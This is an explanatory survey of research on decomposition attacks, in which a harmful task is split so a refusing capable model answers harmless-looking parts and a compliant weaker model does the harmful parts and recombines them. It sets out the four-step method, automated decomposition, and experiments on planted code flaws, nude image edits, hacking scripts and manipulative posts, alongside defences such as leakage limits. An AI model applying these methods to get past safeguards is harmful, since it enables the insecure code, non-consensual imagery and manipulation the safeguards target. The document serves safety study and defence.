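# Splitting harmful tasks across several individually safe language models

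## What it means to combine safe models for a harmful task

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text, code and plans on request. Developers of the most capable models try to stop people from using them to do serious harm, but they mostly test and protect each model separately. Someone can get around that protection by splitting a harmful task across several models. They give the hard but harmless-looking parts to a capable model that would refuse the whole task, and the rest to a less capable model that refuses nothing. This can work even when the capable model behaves exactly as its developer intended.

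Splitting the task is usually called *decomposition*, and assembling the separate answers into a result for the original task is called *recombination*. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a *strong model*, which refuses direct harmful requests, from a *weak model*, which complies with them but is much less capable.

### Refusal training

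Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests it recognises as harmful. It comes late in development, once the model can write fluently. The developer shows the model examples of good replies, some of them refusals, and then rewards it for replies that people or automated graders rate well.

Most of the difficulty lies in recognising which requests are harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) described OpenAI's usual practice as a yes-or-no decision about the user's request, based on the intent that the wording suggests. In the paper's example, o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, received two requests for the same technical information. It answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the one that sounded more like a plan to do damage. The problem is worst for *dual-use* knowledge, which serves both legitimate and harmful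 ends. Medical researchers would be shut out if a model refused every question about viruses, but answering all such questions would occasionally help someone who intends harm.

For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to what Yuan and colleagues call safe-completion training. Automated graders score each reply from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the model's reward is the product of the two scores. A plainly unsafe reply therefore gets no reward, however useful it is, while a reply that keeps to general information, or that refuses and suggests an alternative, can still get a substantial one. The team found that this training made models safer on dual-use requests and made the remaining failures less severe. But the graders score a reply against the request that prompted it. When an ordinary question gets an ordinary answer, both scores are high and the training rewards answering in full, as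 nearly everyone would want.

Recognition also remains uneven. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on the same task while varying the apparent intent between harmless, dual-use and malicious. It found models that looked safe on average but behaved inconsistently across versions of the same task. Some of these changed their behaviour after a minor paraphrase.

### Filters around the model

Developers also place filters around publicly available models. Most of these are classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable and can stop a reply. An input classifier receives the user's request, and an output classifier receives the model's reply without the question that led to it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested an *exchange classifier*, which checks the reply as the model writes it and also takes in the preceding conversation.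 People whom Anthropic had asked to attack the filters found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts against a system with separate input and output classifiers. Against the exchange classifier they found 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. (The two systems guarded different Claude models, which the team thought made little difference.) The added context evidently helps, but it is limited to one conversation.

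A filter's *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, and developers have to decide how high a rate their users will tolerate. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had set Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to react even to requests that were probably harmless, so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. The model's biology filters were even broader at launch and blocked almost everything in the field. Two months later, Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that an update had cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests. A filter meant to catch the separate pieces of a harmful task would have to be very broad, because a well-chosen piece looks like ordinary work. Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn in *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026) that indiscriminate tightening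 would block large amounts of legitimate technical help.

Developers can also look for misuse after it has happened. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers and offline detection of abuse as the company's layers of protection against cyber misuse, and says it is improving how they handle context from several conversations. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to help defend against attacks that run across many requests. Both companies can therefore look beyond a single conversation, but only at traffic on their own services, so they can't see the use of a model that runs on somebody's own computer.

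### Models that anyone can download

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights (the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output) are available for anyone to download. People can run such a model privately and modify it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has contributions from over 100 experts, describes several benefits: researchers can study the model closely, users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and groups that can't afford to train a model can adapt an existing one to a neglected language. Open access also makes the safeguards easier to remove, and a developer who discovers a problem after release cannot recall the copies.

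Removing a model's safety training can be very cheap. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues did it to a large Llama 2 model from Meta for under $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). That model is long out of date, but it is still hard to make open-weight models that robustly resist harmful retraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better than adding defences afterwards, by a factor of ten in one comparison, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Assessments of what a strong model could contribute to misuse should therefore assume that the user also has a compliant weak model.

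"Weak" describes a model's place in a combination, and a weak model may still be very capable by the standards of a few years ago. In early 2026 the same assessment put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. On that estimate, the best open-weight models were already about as capable as the best closed models of early 2025.

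### Two meanings of "safe"

A developer who calls a model safe may mean that it refuses harmful requests, or that it could not do enough harm to matter if it complied.

Claude Fable is safe because of its refusals and filters. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so both have the dangerous abilities. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Claims that a model is unable to do harm rest instead on tests of what it can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concluded that the model fell short of the capabilities the company associates with novel chemical and biological weapons, although the company still applied safeguards because of what the model could do. OpenAI made a purer claim of inability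 about gpt-oss, its open-weight models of 2025, reporting that even versions retrained for harmful purposes did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

Fable can use both kinds of safety on one request. When its biology classifier flags the request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and which Anthropic says cannot help a malicious user as much.

Claims that individual models are safe can be true and still not cover a person who uses two models together. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) explain in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that the strong model fails at the harmful task because it refuses, while the weak model fails because it lacks the skill. A person can therefore combine the strong model's skill with the weak model's compliance. This works only if someone can split the task so that the hard parts look harmless and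 the harmful parts are easy, and if the weak model is good enough to put the answers together.

### The pattern in four steps

Brown and colleagues take a mild example from a 2025 threat report, in which people applied for jobs under false identities and used language models at each stage of recruitment. A version with two models might go as follows.

The applicant, or the weak model on the applicant's behalf, *splits* the task into parts and *assigns* each part to a model. A fraudulent application needs an invented person with an invented career, a cover letter that suits the job, and good answers to interview questions. Inventing the person is dishonest but takes little skill, so it goes to the weak model. The letter and the interview answers take more skill, and honest applicants ask for help with them every day, so they go to the strong model.

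In the *answering* step, the strong model receives a request for a cover letter and writes one, so a filter that examines the exchange has nothing harmful to detect. In the last step, *recombining*, the weak model adds the false name and history to the letter and the answers and makes the details agree. The strong model might well have refused to write the finished application if the applicant had described the plan, but nothing it wrote was objectionable.

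The example is too mild in one respect, because any recent open-weight model can write a decent cover letter, so the strong model adds very little. The important quantity is *uplift*, or how much better an attacker does with the strong model than without it. Uplift is a serious concern only when the weak model can't do the hard parts alone and what it produces with the strong model's help could do grave damage.

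### How this differs from a jailbreak

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce content that its training or filters should withhold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreaks as adversarial prompts designed to circumvent refusal training and elicit harmful assistance. When a jailbreak succeeds, the developer can identify the reply that was a mistake and usually has something to fix. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks and found that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The fix is much less clear when the strong model has written a good cover letter, since teaching it to refuse cover letters would not be a solution.

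Sources differ on whether decomposition counts as a jailbreak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the division of a task into innocuous subtasks in its table of jailbreaking strategies, whereas Jones and colleagues and Russinovich and colleagues treat decomposition as separate. The narrower sense of "jailbreak" seems more useful, since the two problems call for different defences. The distinction is not perfectly sharp in practice, because a badly chosen subtask may reveal its purpose, and the strong model can then refuse it like any other harmful request.

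A multi-turn attack is a jailbreak spread over several messages in one conversation. The attacker adjusts each message based on the last reply and may approach the forbidden subject gradually. No single message has to be alarming, but the conversation as a whole contains the evidence, and both the model and an exchange classifier have access to it. Developers can train and test models against these attacks. OpenAI runs automated multi-turn attacks on its models, and a model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of a set number of attempts. By contrast, when someone splits a task across separate conversations and keeps the purpose out of them, no single conversation contains the evidence.

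A user can also split a task among several calls to a single model. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) considered this arrangement in *LLM Censorship*, where every part has to be permissible and the user must know how to combine the answers. Adding a weak model relaxes both conditions, because it can handle an openly harmful part if that part is easy, and it can combine the answers. Jones and colleagues therefore included a control in which one model handled all the parts, to check that any gain came from combining models rather than just from dividing the task.

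### A short history

In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues argued that a knowledgeable attacker could build a forbidden output from permitted ones, whatever filter the developer used. In 2024 Jones and colleagues ran the first experiments that combined a refusing model with a compliant one, and showed that such pairs could complete harmful tasks at much higher rates than either model alone. By 2026 Russinovich and colleagues had turned the weak, compliant model into an agent, a system that works through a task over many steps. This *orchestrator* had the whole task and asked a strong *consultant* separate questions whenever it got stuck.

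## Why harmless answers can add up to a harmful result

Before releasing a model, developers usually ask whether someone could misuse it. Jones and colleagues extended this question to sets of models and stated it formally.

Each model m in the set M turns a prompt x into an output o = m(x). A test r gives r(o) = 1 if the output is the harmful result the adversary wants and r(o) = 0 if it isn't. At each turn the adversary reviews all the earlier prompts and outputs, chooses a model and a prompt, and receives an output. The adversary wins as soon as r(o) = 1 and fails after N unsuccessful turns.

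Misuse of a single model is the special case in which M has one member, and a developer who tests a model in isolation tests only that case. The definition doesn't require the strong model to write the output that passes the test, and in the attacks that matter here, the weak model writes it. An adversary can also ignore any model that doesn't help, so a larger set never leaves a competent adversary worse off. A developer's assessment of a release can therefore go out of date, even if the released model hasn't changed, when somebody else publishes a model that complements it, so Jones and colleagues want developers to keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use.

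Whether combining models enables misuse is a trivial question unless the adversary's ability is limited. Someone who could already write the harmful output could ask any model to copy it out, and would succeed with one model as easily as with two. Jones and colleagues describe two situations in which such a limit is natural. If the misuse is automated, a person has to settle on a strategy in advance and can't step in to repair each result. If the models are more capable than people, no person could produce the output alone. Their experiments mostly concern automation.

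The definition favors the adversary by assuming that they know r and so can always tell whether an output is good enough. That is often realistic for software, which people can run and check, but a novice may have no way to judge a page of technical instructions.

### A toy calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show how large the effect of combining models could be. Suppose a task has three hard, harmless steps and one easy, harmful step. All four must succeed, and success at one step is independent of success at the others.

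| Who does the work | Chance on each hard step | Chance on the harmful step | Chance on the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3³ × 0.9 ≈ 2% |
| Strong model alone | 0.9 | 0 (it refuses) | 0% |
| Strong model on the hard steps, weak model on the harmful one | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9³ × 0.9 ≈ 66% |

The strong model has behaved perfectly, and the adversary's chance has risen from 2% to 66%.

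If the strong model recognises just one of the hard steps as suspicious and refuses it, the weak model has to attempt that step, and the chance of completing the whole task falls from 66% to 22%. So a defence doesn't need to catch every piece, as long as it catches one the weak model can't do reliably. If the weak model's chance on a hard step is 0.8 instead of 0.3, it can do the whole task alone 46% of the time, and the strong model adds only about 20 percentage points.

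An attacker who can check the weak model's work can also retry failed steps, and so needs the strong model less. With five independent attempts at each step and some way to recognise a correct result, the weak model reaches 58% unaided.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. An early mistake can spoil everything after it, and a model that misunderstands one step is likely to misunderstand a related one. The toy case also leaves out splitting the task and combining the answers. If the weak model split the task properly only half the time, the 66% would fall to 33%.

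### Proofs that safety does not carry over

The strong model in the toy case is safe because it refuses. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that models that are safe because they lack a dangerous ability can also be unsafe in combination. Suppose a forbidden capability requires two other capabilities at once. If one agent has only the first and another has only the second, neither can reach the forbidden capability alone, but they can together.

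The proof depends on some capabilities requiring a combination of others. If each capability required only one other, two agents together could reach only what one or the other could already reach. The paper's intentionally minimal counterexample shows that checking components one at a time can't guarantee the safety of the assembled system. Only experiments can show how often dangerous combinations exist in practice.

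Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach the same conclusion about agents that run programs. They count an agent as unsafe if it ever asks a computer to run a program from some dangerous class. They also prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether even a single agent is safe. If memory and running time are finite, the question can be answered in principle, but answering it can take impossibly long. These further results concern how hard it is to recognise danger, whereas decomposition would be a problem even for a developer who could recognise danger perfectly.

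Improving the strong model on permitted questions can make a withheld answer easier to recover if the evidence for that answer is already scattered among permitted ones. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) gives a lower bound on the chance that a model produces a withheld answer once someone has combined permitted questions. In the simplest case the bound is e^(−L), where L is the model's average loss on the withheld answer. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that answer, so a lower loss means a better guess. A loss of 3 guarantees a chance of at least about 5%, and a loss of 1 guarantees at least about 37%.

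### Permitted pieces and forbidden wholes

In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues based their argument on the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on its parts and how they fit together. They write a forbidden text as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where each e is a permitted piece and S is the structure that joins the pieces. Such a division always exists, because every text consists of letters and a model that couldn't output letters would be useless. If the user requests each piece in a separate conversation, a filter that checks one exchange at a time never receives all of w. The team points out that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, in which several robots together poison a human being through actions that each seem innocent to the robot performing them.

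Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the example of the letters also shows a weakness in the argument. Someone who can put the letters of a forbidden text in the right order must already know the text, so they learn nothing from the model. A permitted piece is valuable only if it contains knowledge the user lacks, and the team thought people would have to assess this case by case.

The paper also considers filters that examine many inputs and outputs at once. It argues that these would escape its strictest impossibility results but still be vulnerable to composition. The most complete remedy it describes is to restrict a model to approved prompts and replies and check every possible combination. That would turn the model into a large lookup table, and the checking could take an unreasonable amount of work. The paper's practical advice is to treat the problem as one of computer security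 and rely more on access controls and user monitoring.

### Forcing an answer and inferring one

A year later, in *A False Sense of Safety*, the same group (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to measure how much the pieces help an adversary. The paper distinguishes two kinds of adversary. A *security adversary*, such as someone using a jailbreak, tries to force the model to produce something from a known set of forbidden outputs, and either succeeds or fails. An *inferential adversary* wants the answer to a forbidden question and doesn't care whether any particular reply is forbidden. An inferential adversary could therefore learn a great deal from a model that never produced a forbidden output, even though that model would defeat every security adversary.

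The measure comes from information theory, which treats learning as a reduction in uncertainty. In the game of Twenty Questions, a player who has to find a number from 1 to 100 does well to ask first whether it is 50 or less, because either answer eliminates half the possibilities. Leakage applies the same idea to the adversary's belief in the correct answer to the forbidden question:

leakage = p(after) × log[p(after) / p(before)]

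Here p(before) is the probability the adversary assigns to the correct answer at the start, and p(after) is the probability after the exchanges with the model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, explains why the logarithm is multiplied by p(after). Confidence rises ninefold both for an adversary who goes from 0.1 to 0.9 and for one who goes from 0.001 to 0.009. The logarithm alone gives both the same score, about 2.20 nats, even though the first adversary now more or less knows the answer and the second still has almost no idea. Multiplying by p(after) gives the first a score of 0.9 × log 9 ≈ 1.98 nats and the second a score of 0.009 × log 9 ≈ 0.02 nats.

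The measure also captures uplift. If an adversary was already 90% sure of a forbidden answer and becomes 99% sure, the change scores only 0.09 nats, because the model added little. The measure counts only movement towards forbidden answers, so a model that makes the adversary confident of something harmless or wrong does not raise the score.

Jones and colleagues' test r and the leakage measure suit different harms. The test r fits a finished product, such as a working program, and does not count partial success. Leakage counts partial progress, but only in knowledge, so it omits the labour that a strong model can save someone who already knows what to do.

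### What small models learned from a larger one

The group's first test used models that are now very old. A small Mistral model (7 billion parameters) broke forbidden questions into subquestions and put the subquestions to Llama 2 70B, which refused nearly all the original questions. The team took 30 questions about illegal activities from each of three public datasets and graded the final answers themselves. On one dataset, Mistral gave relevant answers to 8 of the 30 questions when asked directly and to 27 after consulting Llama 2.

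Most of that gain evidently came from working through the questions in pieces rather than from the strong model. In the control, Mistral put its subquestions to a copy of itself and answered 26. On another dataset, it did better with its own copy (27) than with Llama 2 (23). Glukhov and colleagues also noticed that Mistral's summaries contained knowledge that none of the replies had supplied. They concluded that the small model knew more than it could express when asked directly, which makes the strong model's contribution hard to isolate.

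In the published version, Glukhov and colleagues instead measured leakage on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public dataset used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Because each question had one correct option, they could infer a weak model's belief from the probabilities it assigned to the options. They had small, weak models question a larger model behind filters, and compared decomposition with PAIR, a jailbreak method in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies.

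The experiment covered 126 questions in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in cybersecurity, all chosen because a filter would flag them if asked directly. Three weak models questioned four strong ones, with at most six exchanges per question. Decomposition leaked more than PAIR on average, and the filters flagged it less often. It kept its advantage against a version of Llama 3.1 that had undergone *unlearning*, a procedure meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Unlearning had cut that model's score on the biology questions from 82% to 44%, but the team lacked the computing power to tune the procedure, so the experiment did not test unlearning at its best. Leakage also varied with the weak model, but the three are hard to compare because they began with different abilities and beliefs.

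Parts of the design make high leakage more likely. The researchers left out questions on which the weak model was already nearly certain, and the weak model only had to choose among four options, whereas someone with a real task has to produce the answer without a list. The experts behind WMDP also didn't regard its questions as explicitly dangerous.

The failures help show when decomposition can work. Weak models often wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, which better models would presumably avoid. But some questions asked for an isolated fact that nobody could deduce from other facts. In those cases the subquestion was the original question, so the strong model's filters screened the same question they would have screened without decomposition.

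### A limit on leakage and its price

Glukhov and colleagues modelled their proposed defence on privacy research. Organisations used to anonymise data by removing names, until researchers found that unusual combinations of the remaining details could still identify people. *Differential privacy* adds a controlled amount of noise, which provably limits what the published data reveal about any individual. The equivalent for language models is *information censorship*. A defence meets this standard if the expected leakage about a forbidden question stays below a limit ε for every adversary in a specified collection, whatever k questions the adversary asks.

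Nobody could check every possible set of k questions, so the analysis starts from a limit on how much a single exchange can leak. If each exchange leaks at most ε, then k exchanges leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between the answers. That term is zero under certain conditions, such as when every answer is a fixed function of one underlying truth.

When the dependence term isn't zero, it can account for all of the leakage. Suppose the forbidden question is whether two tossed coins show the same face. Learning how one coin fell leaves the chance of a match at 50%, so each answer on its own leaks nothing and ε could be zero. The two answers together reveal whether the coins match. Since kε is also zero, all of this leakage comes from the dependence term. A developer who has verified only that each answer is harmless therefore has no guarantee that the two together are harmless.

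The team adapted a survey technique that protects respondents by randomising some of their answers, and used it to hold each exchange below ε. The defence passes on the model's real reply with probability t and otherwise returns an uninformative reply, such as an empty one. The value of t is ε divided by the most that any single unprotected reply could leak, capped at 1. If the worst reply would leak 2 nats and the developer sets ε at 0.1, then t is 0.05, and nineteen requests in twenty get an empty reply.

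Even this doesn't stop someone from asking again. After twenty attempts, the chance of at least one real reply is about 64%, and kε reaches 2 nats, as much as the worst reply would leak without any defence. To keep kε at 0.1 over twenty attempts, the developer would have to lower t to 0.0025.

If an empty reply is worth nothing to honest users, the mechanism reduces their expected benefit to exactly t times what it would have been, or 5% in the example with a single exchange. The developer could confine the loss to a few subjects if it knew which questions were safe to exempt, but knowing that would already solve much of the problem. The team offers the mechanism as an illustration of what a guarantee could look like, and it is hard to imagine anyone paying to use such a model.

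A cleverer defence might cost less, but a further theorem limits how much any defence of this kind can offer an honest user. What the user learns from a reply can't exceed the sum of three quantities:

- the leakage limit, ε;
- whatever would remain uncertain about the user's question even to someone who knew the answer to the forbidden one;
- whatever the reply reveals about permissible answers to the forbidden question.

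The proof divides the information the user gets from the reply into a part that overlaps with the forbidden question and a part that doesn't. The overlapping part consists of forbidden conclusions, which the defence limits to ε, and permissible ones. The part that doesn't overlap can't exceed the uncertainty that would remain if the user knew the forbidden answer.

For someone planning a holiday, that remaining uncertainty is large, because knowing how to make a weapon doesn't help them choose a hotel, so the theorem places no real limit on how useful the model can be to them. For a medical researcher whose question the forbidden answer would settle, the remaining uncertainty is zero, and the researcher can learn no more than ε unless the reply points towards permissible answers. The proof therefore shows an unavoidable loss of usefulness only for people whose legitimate questions overlap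 with harmful ones. The limit applies for every forbidden question, so adding more questions to the list can tighten it but never loosen it.

### What the guarantee assumes

The developer first needs a list of forbidden questions and must know which answers are dangerous. A multiple-choice dataset provides both. An open-ended harmful task may have many solutions, including some the developer hasn't thought of, and the theorem covers only what is on the list.

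The developer also has to specify what adversaries already believe. If the collection includes someone who lacks only one crucial fact, a reply that supplies it could leak a lot, so t must be tiny. Leaving such people out makes the model more useful, but then the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The right collection will also change as open-weight models improve. Glukhov and colleagues suggest looking for *information bottlenecks*, pieces of knowledge that an adversary needs but lacks. This seems to be the most practical idea in the work, and it fits the toy calculation, where refusing one hard step cut the adversary's chance of success by two-thirds.

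A less obvious assumption in the proofs is that the adversary reasons perfectly, with beliefs that obey the rules of probability. Such an adversary would gain nothing from consulting a copy of itself, but the Mistral model gained a lot from doing so. Measured leakage in real models can therefore include knowledge that the weak model already had but needed help to bring out, and the bound doesn't account for this.

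The number of exchanges, k, must also be limited. The published experiment allowed six, while a customer of a commercial service can send thousands of requests. The team notes that the simplest defence would be to adjust the limit based on what an adversary has already asked, but considers this unrealistic because people can use separate conversations, accounts and models.

A bound for k questions covers colluding users only if k counts every question they ask as a group. If a developer allows k questions per account, one person with fifty accounts, or fifty people who share their answers, can ask fifty times k questions, so the bound no longer covers them. Monitors that link users could recover some of the missing history, but no developer can count the questions a group asks another company's model.

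## Experiments with a fixed division of labour between two models

Jones and colleagues' definition lets an adversary choose the next model and prompt after reading every earlier reply. Their experiments were simpler, because the team set the order of the steps in advance, gave each model a fixed role and ran the same procedure on every task. They ran the tests in April and May 2024, and the final paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

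All the models are now old. The strong models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest) and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. The weak models, which anyone could download, were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mistral 7B and larger Mixtral, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The best open-weight models have since overtaken Claude 3, so an attacker today would have little need for it. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to current risk, but comparing the arrangements still shows how much a strong model can contribute.

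### Two ways to divide a task

In *manual decomposition*, a person chooses the split. The strong model makes a harmless version of the whole product, such as a secure program or an inoffensive picture, and the weak model edits it into the harmful version. The request to the strong model doesn't mention the edit.

*Automated decomposition* is for tasks that people can't easily split. The weak model receives the harmful task and proposes three related tasks that are supposed to be harmless. The strong model solves these, and the weak model then attempts the original task with the three solutions in its prompt. The solutions are more like worked examples than parts of the original task, so the weak model has to apply whatever is useful in them. This is harder than making an edit, but nobody has to work out how to split each task.

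### Why splitting needs its own control

The team compared each combination with two controls. In the *single-shot* control, one model received the whole harmful task in one request. In the *single-model decomposition* control, one model carried out all the steps. For instance, Llama 2 wrote a sound program and then edited it.

The second control matters because the extra steps alone may help, for example by making a model less likely to refuse. Llama 2 70B refused 46% of requests for flawed code when asked directly, but only 3% when asked to edit a program it had already written. Its success rate rose only from 2% to 3%, so it failed mainly because it lacked skill.

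An attacker with only the weak model would use whichever method works better, making one request or several. The strong model's uplift to the attacker is therefore the gain over the better of these two methods, and this choice of baseline matters for the Mistral models.

### Code with a planted flaw

In the largest experiment, the task was to write a working program with a specified security flaw, which an attacker might slip into shared software and exploit later. Claude 3 Opus generated 100 programming exercises and three possible flaws for each, making 300 cases. An attempt succeeded if GPT-4, which wasn't among the models under test, judged that the program both did its job and contained the flaw. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard errors of up to about 3 points.

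| Weak model | Alone, one request | Alone, both steps | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 | 3 | 39 | 39 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 24 | 17 | 42 | 40 | 50 |
| Mixtral | 25 | 16 | 24 | 30 | 31 |

Sonnet and Opus scored 0% alone under both controls, because they refused every time. Haiku reached 3% at best.

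The paper's headline result is that Llama 2 70B succeeded in 43% of cases with Opus and about 3% without. The gains were smaller for the Mistral models. Mistral 7B already managed 24% in a single request, so Opus doubled its success rate, whereas it multiplied Llama's by thirteen. Mixtral managed 25% in a single request and 24% with Haiku, so Haiku gave no advantage to an attacker who had Mixtral. Opus raised Mixtral's rate to 31%, a gain of 6 points, which is less than twice the standard error if the runs were independent. On their own, both Mistral models did worse in two steps than in one, so the editing step seems to have lowered their success rates. Compared only with Mixtral's own two-step score, Opus's contribution would look like 15 points rather than 6.

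Jones and colleagues call a model safe for a task if it fails at it alone. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time hardly fits this definition, so Llama 2 70B with Claude is a better example of combining two safe models than either Mistral pair.

The experiment also leaves out an easier method. Someone who wants to hide a flaw in shared software could start from sound public code instead of asking Claude to write it. The 43% measures what Claude adds to a weak model that starts from nothing, which may be more than it adds for an attacker who can find existing code online.

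### Images, hacking scripts and manipulative posts

The next table gives success rates in percent for the other three tasks. The strong model was DALL-E 3 for the images and Claude 3 Opus for the rest.

| Task and weak model | Weak model, one request | Weak model, all steps | Weak and strong together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of ordinary activities, Stable Diffusion | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Images in unrealistic settings, Stable Diffusion | 2 | 2 | 30 |
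| Images of yoga on a beach, Stable Diffusion | 0 | 12 | 54 |
| Hacking scripts, Mistral 7B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Hacking scripts, Mixtral | 11 | 8 | 22 |
| Posts aimed at one user, Mistral 7B | 47 | 68 | 72 |
| Posts aimed at two users at once, Mistral 7B | 18 | 25 | 34 |

In the image tests, the task was to produce nude pictures of people in described scenes, using three sets of 100 scenes. DALL-E 3 made an inoffensive picture, and a version of Stable Diffusion then edited it. Alone, DALL-E 3 succeeded at most 1% of the time. Stable Diffusion alone would comply, but its pictures were unrealistic and often didn't match parts of the description. For two of the three sets, the team also worded the harmless requests to make the later edit easier, so those requests were not quite ordinary.

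Team members judged the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which arrangement had produced each one. Of the four experiments, only this one doesn't rely on a language model to judge the results, and it shows some of the largest gains.

For the hacking scripts, the team used automated decomposition on 130 tasks that Claude 3 Opus had generated. Mixtral produced 14 successful scripts in single requests, 11 when it worked from its own examples and 28 when it worked from Opus's. Since its own examples didn't help, the improvement evidently came from the quality of Opus's solutions. Mistral 7B went from 3 successful scripts in single requests to 7 with Opus's examples, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. The team couldn't test the Llama 2 models because the examples were too long for them.

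Splitting the tasks evidently weakened Haiku's refusals even without a second model. When Haiku worked from its own examples instead of answering a single request, its refusal rate fell from 85% to 55% and its success rate on the hacking tasks rose from 4% to 11%. The larger Claude models, Sonnet and Opus, still refused at least 96% of the time.

The task in the last experiment was to use a particular Twitter user's past posts to write new ones that would make that user think less of a particular US politician. To avoid manipulating real people, the team had GPT-4 predict how the user would react. In a harder version, each post had to work on two users at once.

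The paper reports that combining improved on the splitting control by 5% with one user and 33% with two, in relative terms. In percentage points, the gains were 3.7 (from 68.0% to 71.7%) and 8.4 (from 25.3% to 33.7%). The gain for one user is about as large as its standard error and could easily be chance. Most of the improvement in that case came from splitting, which raised Mistral 7B from 47% to 68%. The authors suggest that combining matters more on harder tasks. The results for two users fit that idea, but they come from a single pair of models because Claude's rate limits made wider tests impractical.

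### Splitting with a single model

The workshop paper *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together* (Srivastav and Zhang, 2025) studied splitting with copies of a single model. One copy, the decomposer, turned a harmful request into a list of harmless-looking questions. Another copy answered them, and a third, the combiner, wrote a final reply from the original request and the answers. The arrangement therefore resembles the splitting control in Jones and colleagues' work more than their combinations of different models.

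The tests covered six older models and 520 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. The models gave replies that counted as successes for 4% to 26% of the requests when asked directly, and for 78% to 95% with the three roles. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only closed model, rose from 9% to 95%.

These rates are much higher than those in the earlier experiments, but the standard for success was much lower. The judge, Mixtral, was told to count a reply as a success if it addressed the request in any way, even as fiction or with warnings. Only an outright refusal or an irrelevant reply counted as a failure, so a vague or incorrect answer would pass. The experiment therefore shows that the models stopped refusing, but it gives little evidence of whether they could have helped anyone do harm.

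The combiner was given the whole harmful request and could have refused, so the result is an ordinary failure of refusal training. Srivastav and Zhang suggest that a better-aligned model, or one that reasons more, might refuse at this step. Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus had already done so in the 2024 experiments, refusing every time the procedure required them to add a flaw to their own sound code. An attacker with only those models could not have completed the last step.

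### How far to trust the scores

Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge because having experts check the 12,000 programs in the planted-flaw experiment would have cost far too much. Some members of the team also struggled to assess the code without help from a language model. GPT-4 judged the programs only by reading them, so a success in this experiment is weaker evidence than a successful run.

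The authors argue that a judge's mistakes should affect single models and combinations about equally. They also point out that in the hacking and manipulation experiments the same weak model wrote the final output with and without help. This defence is less convincing for the planted flaws, because much of the final program could be Claude's work, and a judge that is lenient towards polished code would then favour the combination.

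Automated graders can miss many mistakes. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) planted realistic mistakes in chemistry instructions. A grader that looked for expected technical terms caught about a tenth of them, and the researchers' improved method caught about half. Although this test used chemistry instructions rather than programs, and GPT-4 may find a flaw more easily when told to look for it, the result is a reason not to read much into differences of a few percentage points. Grading errors are much less likely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%, especially since people who didn't know the source of each image found a similar pattern.

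The manipulation experiment has a more basic problem, because GPT-4 simulated the readers as well as acting as the judge. The results therefore reflect which posts GPT-4 predicted would work. The histories came from accounts linked to a Russian disinformation operation rather than from ordinary voters. The team chose these accounts partly because the data were public and raised fewer privacy concerns.

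The programming and hacking tasks were also synthetic. The team generated them with Claude 3 Opus because its exercises were harder than those of the other models they tried, and acknowledged that the tasks were slightly less varied than ones written by people would have been. Tasks written by Opus may also suit Opus as a helper. Brown and colleagues object that later strong models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, don't refuse the paper's example tasks. An attacker could ask one of those models to do the whole task, so the tasks can't be used to measure what combining models adds.

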